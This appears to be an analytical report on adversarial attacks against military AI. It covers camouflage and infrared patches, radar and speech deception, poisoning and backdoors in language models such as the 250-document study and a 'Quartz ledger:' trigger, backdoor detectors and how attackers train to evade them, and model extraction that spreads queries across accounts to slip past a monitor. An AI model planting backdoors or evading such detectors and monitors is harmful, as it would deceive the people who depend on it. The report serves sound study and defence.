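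Putting a reflector on each vehicle lowered the detector's precision from 57 to 32 per cent. Scattering reflectors at random had no measurable effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its precision on vehicles carrying them rose to 56 per cent. The retrained model had learned one arrangement, a single reflector in the centre of the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues expect that a large enough reflector, or several together, could still cover a target completely. But reflectors show up as bright spots, which could prompt the defender to inspect them with a camera.

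An enemy with the right transmitter could instead send false echoes that deceive both software and analysts. This attack exploits how the radar works and would succeed whether or not the defender used AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, apart from digital attacks, AI doesn't appear to add a practical weakness to this kind of radar. The test did not involve driving a vehicle with a reflector past a radar, so it supports the conclusion less firmly than a field trial would.

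The signals-intelligence test used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and a model that identified the speaker correctly 82 per cent of the time. The computed attack, which came from earlier work by Carlini and Wagner, adds static too faint for people to notice. In one demonstration, it caused software to transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward".

| Change to the recording | Speaker identified correctly |
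|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Audible static | 56% |
| Sampling rate 10 per cent lower | 32% |

The sampling rate is how many times a second a recorder measures the sound. Lowering it by a tenth takes no knowledge of the model, and Zhang and colleagues say listeners don't notice the difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the computed attack, though, because Carlini and Wagner designed it to corrupt transcription and Zhang and colleagues used it to disguise a speaker. Against transcription, it could succeed every time if the attacker had full knowledge of the model and direct access to the audio file. It failed when the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio.

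The simple methods have a weakness too, because a defender with enough examples could detect the tampering. A statistical comparison separated recordings with altered volume, static or sampling rate from untouched ones. The computed attack was much harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues also cite FAKEBOB, a newer attack that needs only the model's outputs. It succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of tests through the air, but most of those tests put the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room. Zhang and colleagues think computed attacks may be closer to military use in speech than in any other area.

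Speech is also the only area where the team directly compared a computed attack with ordinary deception. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their patches with simple camouflage. The finding that ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective therefore rests on one set of speech measurements and, for cameras, on the reasonable judgement that simple camouflage costs less than a computed pattern.

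### What the defences cost

Zhang and colleagues tested several defences, and each had a drawback. One was to keep spare models and replace the one in service if an enemy stole its weights. An attacker who knew nothing about the models cut accuracy to between 10 and 12 per cent when three models had each learned from a third of the data, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all of it. This defence therefore makes sense mainly when theft is likely or data is plentiful.

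Scrambling the pixels of every image before analysis made attacks much less effective, whatever the attacker knew about the model. It also lowered accuracy by 20 per cent on ordinary pictures, because image models rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which scrambling breaks up. An army using this defence would lose that accuracy every day, even if nobody ever attacked the model.

Retraining lowered the radar detector's precision by only one point, but it works only after someone has noticed the attack and collected examples. The defender can also analyse each image at several sizes, since a patch that works at one size will seldom work at all of them, the same weakness that ruined the Jeep patches. This takes more computing and possibly a separate model for each scale. If the defender lacks the resources, Zhang and colleagues recommend one model that can recognise very small targets,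 which lets the defender's aircraft stay farther away and forces the attacker to use larger patches.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend sensor fusion, which they examined through an accident rather than an experiment. In 2018 an automated Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its label for her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movements, so it failed to predict in time that she would cross the car's path. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a simple majority vote would also have failed. They conclude that a fused system should keep following an object even when its sensors disagree about what it is.

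*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) reports sea trials of a fusion system for remotely operated vessels, which combines inputs such as cameras, radar and the identity signals that ships broadcast. In the best cases, it reduced the loss from successful patch and spoofing attacks by 100 per cent compared with less protected systems, and the loss from attacks that combined several perturbations by 35 per cent. An attacker could still deceive a basic version of fusion by broadcasting a false ship identity from the position of a small real object, such as a buoy. The camera, the radar and the radio signal would then all report something there, which would make the deception more convincing. Walter and colleagues added further checks to deal with this.

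### Patches seen from the air

The main counter-example to RAND's field test is an earlier trial by Du and colleagues in 2021. Roof patches about 1.2 by 0.8 metres cut a detector's scores for full-size cars to between 20 and 75 per cent of their usual level. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) puts the camera at about 40 metres (130 feet) above a street and 60 metres (200 feet) above a car park. Both heights are well above the one at which the Jeep patches stopped working. Woo and Lee's physical results reproduce those of Du and colleagues, so the two papers count as one field trial.

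Du and colleagues knew the detector completely and computed each patch from footage of the place where they would test it, so the patch suited the scale and the background. A tank crew would rarely have these advantages. The detector misses a car only if the car's score falls below the threshold for reporting an object, so a lower score does not always mean a missed car. In the digital tests, random patterns lowered the scores by 29 per cent on the street and 51 per cent in the car park. The field trial compared patched cars with bare ones, so part of the drop there may come from covering the roof with any material.

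In Woo and Lee's new digital tests, strips laid on the ground around a car lowered its score by 86 per cent and a roof patch lowered it by 73 per cent, but the roof patch worked better in the field trial. This is another reason not to trust digital results. They suggest that strips have to be in exactly the right place relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. Simulating fog, rain and snow during the design of the patches should have made them more robust, but it made the score reductions smaller.

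Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tried to remove several of these faults before testing. They measured the colours their printer could produce, limited the patch to what would fit on a vehicle's flat panel, and filtered out detail too fine for a camera at altitude. In simulation, with full knowledge of the target and a view from nearly overhead, the attack worked on 69 per cent of images from 19 to 30 metres, 18 per cent from 30 to 40 metres, and 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. It never worked at angles more than 60 degrees from vertical.

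Those rates apply to a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image. Against object detectors, the type of model RAND attacked, the computed pattern raised the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over a plain decal of the same size. Between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success came from having any decal at all. Trials that did not test a plain decal for comparison may therefore have overstated the effect of their patterns.

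Shrestha and colleagues then photographed printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles from distances scaled to represent 21 to 49 metres. None of the 21 attempts succeeded. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 21 failures is (1 − *p*)²¹, which is above 5 per cent whenever *p* is below 13.3 per cent. The test therefore cannot exclude the 12.1 per cent success rate that the simulation had predicted for near-vertical views. They did not test a full-size vehicle outdoors, and they warn readers not to cite their upper bound on the success rate as if they had.

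Painting the whole vehicle could avoid the size limit of a roof panel. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tests this in simulation, again assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. The camouflage works better from high angles, because the detector can still recognise the vehicle from the side by its tyres. But the detector was already less reliable from above, as its precision on an ordinary vehicle fell from about 98 per cent at ground level to 45 per cent from 60 degrees above.

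Bright computed patterns are also easy for people to notice, which is a drawback on a battlefield. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing designed to hide people from reconnaissance drones by deceiving human observers as well as detectors. It criticises earlier work for concentrating on flat images.

### Infrared patches from a military university

The strongest recent physical results are attacks on infrared sensors, which reconnaissance drones can use in darkness. Earlier attacks used light bulbs or heating films, but *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that these are hard to use for long because they need power and careful control. Later designs used insulating materials.

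*AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that changes how strongly a surface radiates heat instead of changing its temperature. The patch is made of aluminium foil and insulating tape, and a thermal camera shows it as a pattern of dark and light squares although all of it is about equally warm. Most of the team work at China's National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces, and they present the work as a way to help military assets survive in battle. Chinese military researchers are therefore testing attacks of this kind on physical targets, even though the procurement requests to companies in the CSET study didn't include them.

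The researchers had full knowledge of the target detector and tested the patches on people's upper bodies. Indoors, at distances of 2 to 8 metres, the patches prevented detection 94 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 82 per cent against vegetation and 53 per cent in urban surroundings. Patterns computed for one background worked better there but badly elsewhere. For example, the pattern for open country prevented detection 91 per cent of the time against vegetation and 31 per cent in urban surroundings.

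To solve this, Chen and colleagues built a panel of 24 electrically controlled cells that can switch between patterns. When set to the right pattern for each place, the panel succeeded 82 per cent of the time in the field and 56 per cent in town. The general-purpose foil patch did about as well, so there is not yet clear evidence that switching improves on foil. In digital tests, the foil pattern defeated several other detectors more than half the time, but it beat YOLOv8, a newer version of its original target, only 24 per cent of the time.

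Infrared research also challenges RAND's case for sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that computed attacks were limited to one type of sensor. *MEC-Patch* (2026) describes a single patch meant to defeat both visible and infrared vehicle detectors, using a library of metals, polymers and coatings with known colour and heat-radiating properties. Its evaluation uses public image collections, including drone pictures. If such patches work outdoors, pairing a daylight camera with a thermal one will protect less than it seems to, though adding radar would still help.

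The main physical trials compare as follows. In all of them the attacker had full knowledge of at least one target model.

| Trial | Target | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Cars | 40 to 60 m | Scores fell to 20–75% of usual |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Jeep | Mostly 120 m | No frame worked as intended |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Model vehicles | Scaled to 21–49 m | 0 of 21 hidden |
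| Chen and colleagues | People | 2 to 8 m indoors | 94% indoors, 53–82% outdoors |

These trials weaken RAND's claim about height but don't overturn its doubts about hiding vehicles from aerial surveillance. None of them hid a full-size moving vehicle from an unfamiliar model at 120 metres, let alone from a high-flying aircraft. The doubts apply less to a small drone that closes in on its target, because the pattern grows in the image as the drone approaches. Even then, getting close helps the attacker less than Chen's indoor results suggest, because a useful patch has to work from the moment the drone could first identify its target. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers the last 8 metres in 0.4 seconds, and by then it will probably hit a person it recognised from farther away.

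### False alarms and altered images

RAND left out two kinds of attack that may be easier than hiding. One is using decoys to cause false alarms. The patches in the Jeep study were better suited to this than to hiding, since they produced many false detections on a screen, and some still did when printed and photographed from close up. A decoy patch can also be large and stay in one place, which removes two of the main objections to using patches to hide a vehicle. However, an inflatable tank can serve the same purpose and also deceive people.

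The other omission is digital intrusion, in which an attacker alters images after the camera has taken them. Zhang and colleagues excluded it because someone inside a military network could do more damage by other means. Hartnett and colleagues describe an exception in which one organisation collects the images and another analyses them, so an attacker could alter them on the way without controlling either network. A state might also prefer changing a few pixels to disabling a server if it wanted its attack to look like a malfunction. For such attacks, the digital results from the Jeep study would be a better guide than the failed desert test. The defender could still try the easy countermeasure of resizing each image slightly before analysis, which cancelled at least one of those patches.

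## Experiments on poisoning, backdoors and theft

A printed patch has to work at the right distance and in the available light. An attacker who corrupts a model during training can teach it to respond to almost any sign, including one that a drone can easily see from the air. But the attacker must reach the training data or code long before the battle. Researchers have measured how little poisoned data a backdoor needs, how often defenders find one, and how much an attacker can copy from a finished model.

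### How a backdoor passes its tests

To plant the orange-panel backdoor in the armoured-vehicle model, an attacker slips pictures of tanks with the panel on the turret, labelled "lorry", in among the honest ones. Training then looks for the weights *w* that minimise

Σ *L*(*w*; *x*, *y*) + Σ *L*(*w*; *x* + *t*, "lorry")

The left-hand sum covers the clean pictures *x* and their labels *y*, the right-hand sum covers the poisoned ones, and *t* is the panel. Weights that ignore the panel do well on the clean pictures and badly on the poisoned ones. Weights that classify any picture with the panel as a lorry can do well on both, because no clean picture shows a tank with the panel. The model therefore learns to use the panel as it would any other useful clue.

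A backdoored model can therefore score as well as a clean one on pictures without the trigger, and testers are unlikely to find the backdoor by chance. If a similar panel appears by chance in one frame in 100,000, a test of 10,000 frames has only a 9.5 per cent chance of including one. That frame would add a single mistake to the 500 that a model with 95 per cent accuracy makes in such a test anyway.

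Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes language models trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. Poisoned examples taught them to agree with the user whenever the question began with "Quartz ledger:". Without that phrase, they answered about 88 per cent of questions correctly, as clean models did. With it, they followed the wrong suggestion almost every time.

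### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoning language models assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

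The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (also called weights) from scratch. Larger models received more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or part of one. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random. They ran each combination three times and trained 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. The team gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more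 than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

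Needing only a constant number of poisoned documents makes an attacker's planning much easier. A state can prepare the documents before it knows how large the next model will be, and it doesn't have to write more as developers collect more text. A larger collection also offers more places to plant them. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, so getting 250 pages into a public dataset looks feasible.

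The pattern also held for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. This test is closer to military practice, because the Pentagon customises commercial models with its own data.

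Gibberish is easy to produce, though, because any nonsense will do. A useful military backdoor would have to produce a specific, believable falsehood, such as reporting one brigade's tanks as lorries, and do so only on the right occasion. Souly and colleagues did get a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German on a trigger, which is more specific than gibberish but still far simpler than such a falsehood. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

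Another obstacle is the several further rounds of training that developers put a model through before release. The team did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive them. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had arranged the poisoned examples. In an earlier experiment, gibberish backdoors did survive such training, but the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on relatively little text for their size.

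The result also provides little evidence about whether an attacker could get poisoned data into a military training set. Anyone can publish 250 web pages, but adding 250 labelled frames to an army's store of drone footage requires access that few people have. For a model trained only on that footage, the small number of poisoned samples needed matters mainly if the attacker already has an insider.

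### What TrojAI found

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The programme was designed for an agency that had bought a model from an outside supplier and had to check it for backdoors without having seen its training.

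Test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research groups submitted detection software, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran on models that the groups had never seen.

Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has clean ones for comparison. The oddities become hard to find in large models. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that makes the model misbehave. It needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the programme's most successful approach.

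The programme came to score backdoor detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On object detectors, the models most relevant to drones, the trigger-inversion tool ODSCAN scored 0.951 in one round and 0.926 in a harder one. It took a few hundred seconds per model, whereas several older scanners took 50 hours on average. ODSCAN searches mainly for patches, which makes sense for models that use cameras because an attacker can fix a patch to a real vehicle but can't easily alter a whole scene.

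The test conditions favoured the detectors. Before the two object-detector rounds, the research groups received 144 and 121 example models from those rounds. An army checking one supplier's model would rarely have such a collection. Many detectors were also very sensitive to details such as how long the target model had trained and what the trigger looked like. Software that scored 0.93 on the programme's models would therefore probably score lower on an unfamiliar military model.

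The clearest evidence that detection results depend on test conditions came from language models. Four groups achieved a perfect AUC of 1 in a round where every trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The test team then tried the groups' detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The sample was small, and in an earlier question-answering round weaker backdoors typically lowered the score by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker who knows how buyers test models could choose a less reliable trigger to avoid detection.

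How much an unreliable trigger limits an attacker depends on the target. If a trigger works 30 per cent of the time and an attacker can try it ten times on a chatbot, the chance of at least one success is 97 per cent. Repeated tries don't help an attacker who needs to keep a tank hidden in every frame of a video.

False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because trigger inversion can mistake accidental patterns in clean models for planted backdoors. A clean model might learn to associate cows with grass, for example. Reese and colleagues call these patterns "natural trojans". Finding one still helps a defender, because an enemy could exploit it without planting anything.

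Removing backdoors remains an unsolved problem. In a late-2024 snapshot of the language-model repair results, the best entry left triggers working 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 76 per cent for a sample program that NIST supplied as a template. An army that finds a backdoor may therefore have to discard the model. The programme's researchers also ran their detectors on models in public repositories and found no coordinated attacks.

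### Newer detectors

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has produced one of the best recent results in detecting backdoors. It relies on language models memorising some of their training text. The scanner has a suspect model generate text freely, searches the output for fragments of poisoned examples, and reconstructs the trigger from them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have a 5.5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

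The scanner works less well when the trigger is a subject rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated passages was related to the backdoor. A military trigger might well be a subject, such as any question about a particular strait.

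Khilar's method examines the weights without running the suspect model. It compares them with those of the original model and a handful of clean fine-tuned versions, then ranks every token by how unusually fine-tuning changed the model's response to it. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The method found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models. Khilar then trained models to keep the method's score low, as an attacker might. Detection fell to 0 of 2 at every setting, while the triggers still worked every time.

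Other defences need less access to the model but are less likely to find a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed each of six models its own output. Triggers surfaced in 2.16 per cent of rounds, and clean models produced false alarms in 0.17 per cent. If rounds were independent, a tester would need about 137 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding a trigger. A test that long would also raise at least one false alarm on about 21 per cent of clean models.

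Filtering the training data did worse. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who offers developers poisoned data with the promise of better scores on popular tests. A filter that removed the least predictable text caught at most 2.8 per cent of the poisoned examples when set to discard 5 per cent of the clean ones. Discarding 5 per cent of all examples at random would have caught more. The filter failed because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text.

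| Method | What the defender needs | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model, able to run | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models |
| Khilar's weight reading | Weights, the original model, clean versions | 14 of 14 backdoors, 0 of 2 against a prepared attacker | 0 of 6 models in a separate test |
| Output-to-input loops | Access to outputs | 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds |
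| Filtering strange text | The training data | 0 to 2.8% of poisoned examples | Up to 5% of clean examples |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Most of them also come from tests in which the attacker made no effort to evade the detector. A state capable of planting a backdoor could presumably also download the published detectors and test the backdoor against them.

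Theory suggests that the attacker's access also matters. Khilar reviews cryptographic research showing that someone who sets a model's weights directly can plant a backdoor in certain simple networks that no efficient inspection will find. By one argument, an attacker who can only poison data is more limited, because if training can learn the backdoor from examples, an inspector with the weights can in principle reconstruct it. A dishonest model supplier would therefore be harder to catch than an outsider who plants documents in the training data.

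### Copying a model through its answers

To detect model extraction, defenders often watch for customers with unusual query patterns. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker uses many accounts in *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026). Most of the team work for the German arm of the defence company Thales, and they presented the study at a military communications conference that May.

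The attack used 2,500 queries against a model that recognised handwritten digits with 98.4 per cent accuracy. A defence called PRADA analysed the spacing between each client's queries and raised an alarm when the pattern looked abnormal. PRADA needed at least 50 queries from a client to run its test. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of attack queries that PRADA caught, and F1 combines the two.

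| Attack and defence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients, watched separately | No correct alarms | 0% | 0% |
| 400 clients, watched together | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| Watched together, 99% harmless queries added | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

With 400 clients taking turns, each sent only six or seven queries, so PRADA never ran its test on any of them. Just 52 clients would have been enough if each had sent 49 queries.

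Pooling all the queries exposed the attack again, until the attackers hid it among harmless queries. PRADA then caught almost every attack query, but only because it flagged almost everything. Attack queries made up 1 per cent of the traffic and 1 per cent of the alarms, so a flagged query was no more likely to be an attack than any other. Hiding the attack this way raises the total from 2,500 queries to about 250,000, or 625 per client, which is close to the average per account in the mass querying of Claude that Anthropic reported.

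The experiment shows that a coordinated attacker can defeat this defence, but not that the attacker ends up with a good copy. Schwarzer and colleagues give no accuracy for the stolen model, and handwritten digits are among the easiest things to recognise. Copying a model that distinguishes vehicles in drone footage would probably take many more queries. On a closed military network, the attacker would also have to hijack dozens of accounts instead of opening them.

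An attacker who successfully copies a model has all of the copy's weights, which turns a black-box problem into a white-box one. The attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the loss, try thousands of camouflage patterns on the copy in private, and then use only the finished pattern against the real model.

The conversion is incomplete, because the attacker fits the pattern to the copy and it still has to transfer to the original. Training the copy on the original's answers should help, since the copy then learns some of the original's mistakes as well as its correct labels. An attacker who steals the weights has the original itself, so the pattern doesn't need to transfer. However, RAND's knowledge test suggests that a copy may be of little use to an attacker who already has similar data. It could be more useful for finding natural trojans, because an attacker can run trigger inversion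 on a copy just as a defender runs it on the original.

### Recovering the training data

*An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that measures how much an image model reveals about its training data. The US Military Academy at West Point sponsored the work. For each category that the model can output, the tool generates images that strongly activate that category. A second model captions the images, and the tool checks whether someone could infer the category.

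The tool averages four scores from 0 to 100. They measure whether an independent model assigns the generated images to the right category, whether the captions suggest the right label, whether the images suggest it, and how well an attacker could train a substitute model on the images. An average below 55 counts as low risk and one above 65 as high risk. On ten everyday categories, such as animals and vehicles, one common network design scored 69 and another 56.

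The team then tested a classifier for five categories of military vehicle: air defence, tanks, self-propelled artillery and two families of Soviet-designed armoured carriers. It scored 40.9. They repeated the test after tuning the attack's image generator and captioning models on the target's own training data, an advantage a real attacker wouldn't have, and the score rose to 46.0. Both scores count as low risk.

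Even those scores probably overstate the leak. The independent model recognised 97 to 100 per cent of the generated images. But Shumaker and colleagues explain that the process keeps only images the target already classifies correctly, and that this score doesn't capture what a picture really shows. The other three scores average 21 in the basic test and 29 in the tuned one, while random guessing among five categories would score about 20. The substitute models were only 25 and 29 per cent accurate on new pictures, compared with about 70 per cent for the target.

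Shumaker and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the target's modest accuracy, since a model that has learned little about tanks can leak little about them, so a better classifier might leak more. The method also uses the model's internal layers, which makes it better suited to a drone captured with its model intact than to a service that returns only labels. On this evidence, an enemy who recovered such a drone would gain more by using the model to design camouflage than by trying to reconstruct its training pictures.

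### Models trained on classified data

A language model trained on secret documents could be a more valuable target. According to MIT Technology Review, the Pentagon plans to have commercial models trained on classified data. Training writes some of that data into the model's weights, so a thief who copied the weights could question the model for months, with no access controls and no log of the questions. When a finished model only reads a classified document to answer a question, its weights don't change, and a separate system can control which documents it may open.

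Microsoft's scanner finds poisoned examples by exploiting the tendency of language models to repeat text from their training. This is evidence that a thief could search a model for intelligence reports in the same way. The Harry Potter test suggests a limit, since the model almost never mentioned the hidden subject when writing freely. But a thief who knows what to look for, such as the location of a particular submarine base, could ask about it directly.

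The thief would still have trouble telling which of the model's answers came from its training data and which were made up. Language models produce falsehoods that sound confident, and a fact that appeared in only one report may not be recoverable. The answers would be most valuable to a state that could check them against other intelligence. Such a state might also learn what the Americans don't know, although a model's failure to mention a secret airfield is weak evidence that nobody in Washington has found it.

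If an American model were trained on classified data, even a state with strong models of its own would have a reason to steal it, because the weights might contain intelligence that the state couldn't get by building a better model. The attacker could also use the weights to test how the model responds to planted documents. Copying the model by querying it would be a poorer substitute, since the copy would capture only what the attacker thought to ask about.

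Training on classified data could also make poisoning easier in one respect. Intelligence archives contain intercepted messages and captured documents, many of which an enemy wrote, so that enemy could place text in the dataset without entering an American network. It would not know which messages the Americans had collected or chosen for training, so it might have to send far more than 250 poisoned messages.

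## What each kind of attack demands of a state

A battalion can hide a tank from a drone's AI model with a camouflage net it already owns, while hiding the same tank by planting a backdoor in the model might take a spy, a team of engineers and two years. Published threat assessments give some idea of who could carry out each kind of attack, but most come from computer security, so they cover theft and intrusion in far more detail than camouflage or jamming.

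### What a state has and a gang usually lacks

States can place people inside the companies they want to attack. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) describes a North Korean group that used AI-enhanced false identities and American front companies to get remote jobs at technology firms. The group accounted for 47 per cent of the state-sponsored, hands-on intrusions that CrowdStrike recorded in the industry. The jobs earned money for North Korea's weapons programmes, but someone in a similar job labelling drone footage could corrupt a model without breaking in. A gang can also bribe an employee, but a state can wait years for its recruit to be promoted and offer them refuge afterwards.

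Governments have power over suppliers on their own territory. RAND's 2024 study of AI model theft, *Securing AI Model Weights*, warns that companies are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. Russia's V2U drone ran on a Chinese-made computer, so China may have been able to get into the drone's supply chain more easily than Ukraine could.

An army at war also collects wrecked enemy drones. It can repair one, fly it over its own tanks on a test range, and repaint the tanks until the drone's model stops detecting them. RAND's researchers had one Jeep and made 22 videos, whereas an army could repeat the trial for months against the real model. Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, can then show whether the disguise works in battle. Such confirmation is usually hard to get, but the attacker has it if enemy drone operators report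 an empty valley while 30 tanks are crossing it.

Legal protection lets government hackers keep working after they are exposed. CrowdStrike has tracked a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda since 2021, and the group was still breaking into networks in October 2026. One of its operations that month also shows the value of patience. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the hackers attacked a Greek government body using authentication keys from a 2022 copy of its mail directory. The victim had probably never changed those keys. The hackers got further into the network with a key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak. Public accounts don't identify who first obtained these keys, but someone had kept them until they became useful.

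Such stockpiles make each further attack cheaper. RAND gives $500,000 as an example of the cost of buying or developing a way to break into a web browser. A service that used it in 20 operations would pay $25,000 for each, while a gang that needed it once would pay the full price.

### RAND's ladder of attackers

RAND's study sorts operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The levels describe operations rather than countries, so one intelligence service may run some operations at OC2 and others at OC5.

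| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 from varied professions | One year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
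| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as an angry employee, who have less money and skill than a criminal group but much better access.

The budgets leave out most of what a state contributes. In an OC4 operation, $10 million spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would cover little besides salaries. The operation relies on computers, legal cover and means of intercepting communications that the state already has. A gang with $10 million would still fall short of OC4, because it can't tap a national telephone network or order the police not to pursue its hackers.

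RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights or get closer to them, and rates eight as probably feasible only at OC4 or OC5. States also have an advantage in many of the others. RAND's summary of the study (2024) gives an amateur less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and a top state more than 80 per cent.

These figures are rough summaries of expert opinion about attacks on an average technology company with basic security. A classified military network should be harder to enter. The experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels, partly because the best operations rarely become public. But each score covers a single operation, and RAND thinks the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a state attacked ten contractors, with an independent 5 per cent chance of getting into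 each, it would have a 40 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

The ladder has not changed since 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) reprints it and applies it to the theft of the methods behind AI models, listing 44 ways to steal those methods. The experts consulted for the paper rated human spying as highly feasible at every level, so attackers other than states can do it too. They gave these ratings around a workshop in May 2025, more than a year before the AI hacking tools of 2026 spread.

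### Six routes to the same model

RAND's study deliberately leaves out data poisoning and doesn't cover camouflage or jamming, so a comparison of all the routes has to draw on other evidence. In the table, entries marked with a dagger (†) have a published source, and the rest are judgements. "Systems reached" means how many enemy systems one successful attack could affect.

| Route | Access | Knowledge | Preparation time | Relative cost | Chance of detection | How long the effect lasts | Systems reached |
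|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the sensor | The scene it records† | Little for nets, much for computed patterns† | Days for nets, months for patterns | Low to medium | High with regular use | Days to weeks after discovery† | Drones with similar models |
| Corrupting open or commercial data | A source that developers use† | What they will collect | Months to years | Low | Low | Until retraining on clean data | Every model that learns from it |
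| Compromising a supplier or shared base model | The supplier's staff, code or systems† | How the supplier builds its product | A year or more | High | Low to medium | Until customers replace the product | Up to thousands of customers† |
| Entering the network | A stolen key or neglected system† | The network more than the model | Hours if exposed†, years if isolated | Low if exposed†, very high if isolated | High with fast AI tools†, lower for patient spies† | Until eviction, sometimes years† | Whatever the network controls |
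| Stealing the model | A server or a captured drone† | Where the copies are | Days with a usable wreck, a year for an OC4 operation† | Low with a wreck, high from a server | Low | Until the owner replaces the model | None directly, many through later attacks |
| Striking or jamming computers and links | A weapon or transmitter within range | Location or frequency | Hours to weeks for an equipped force | Medium | Near certain | Minutes for jamming, months for a strike | One area, or all users of a data centre† |

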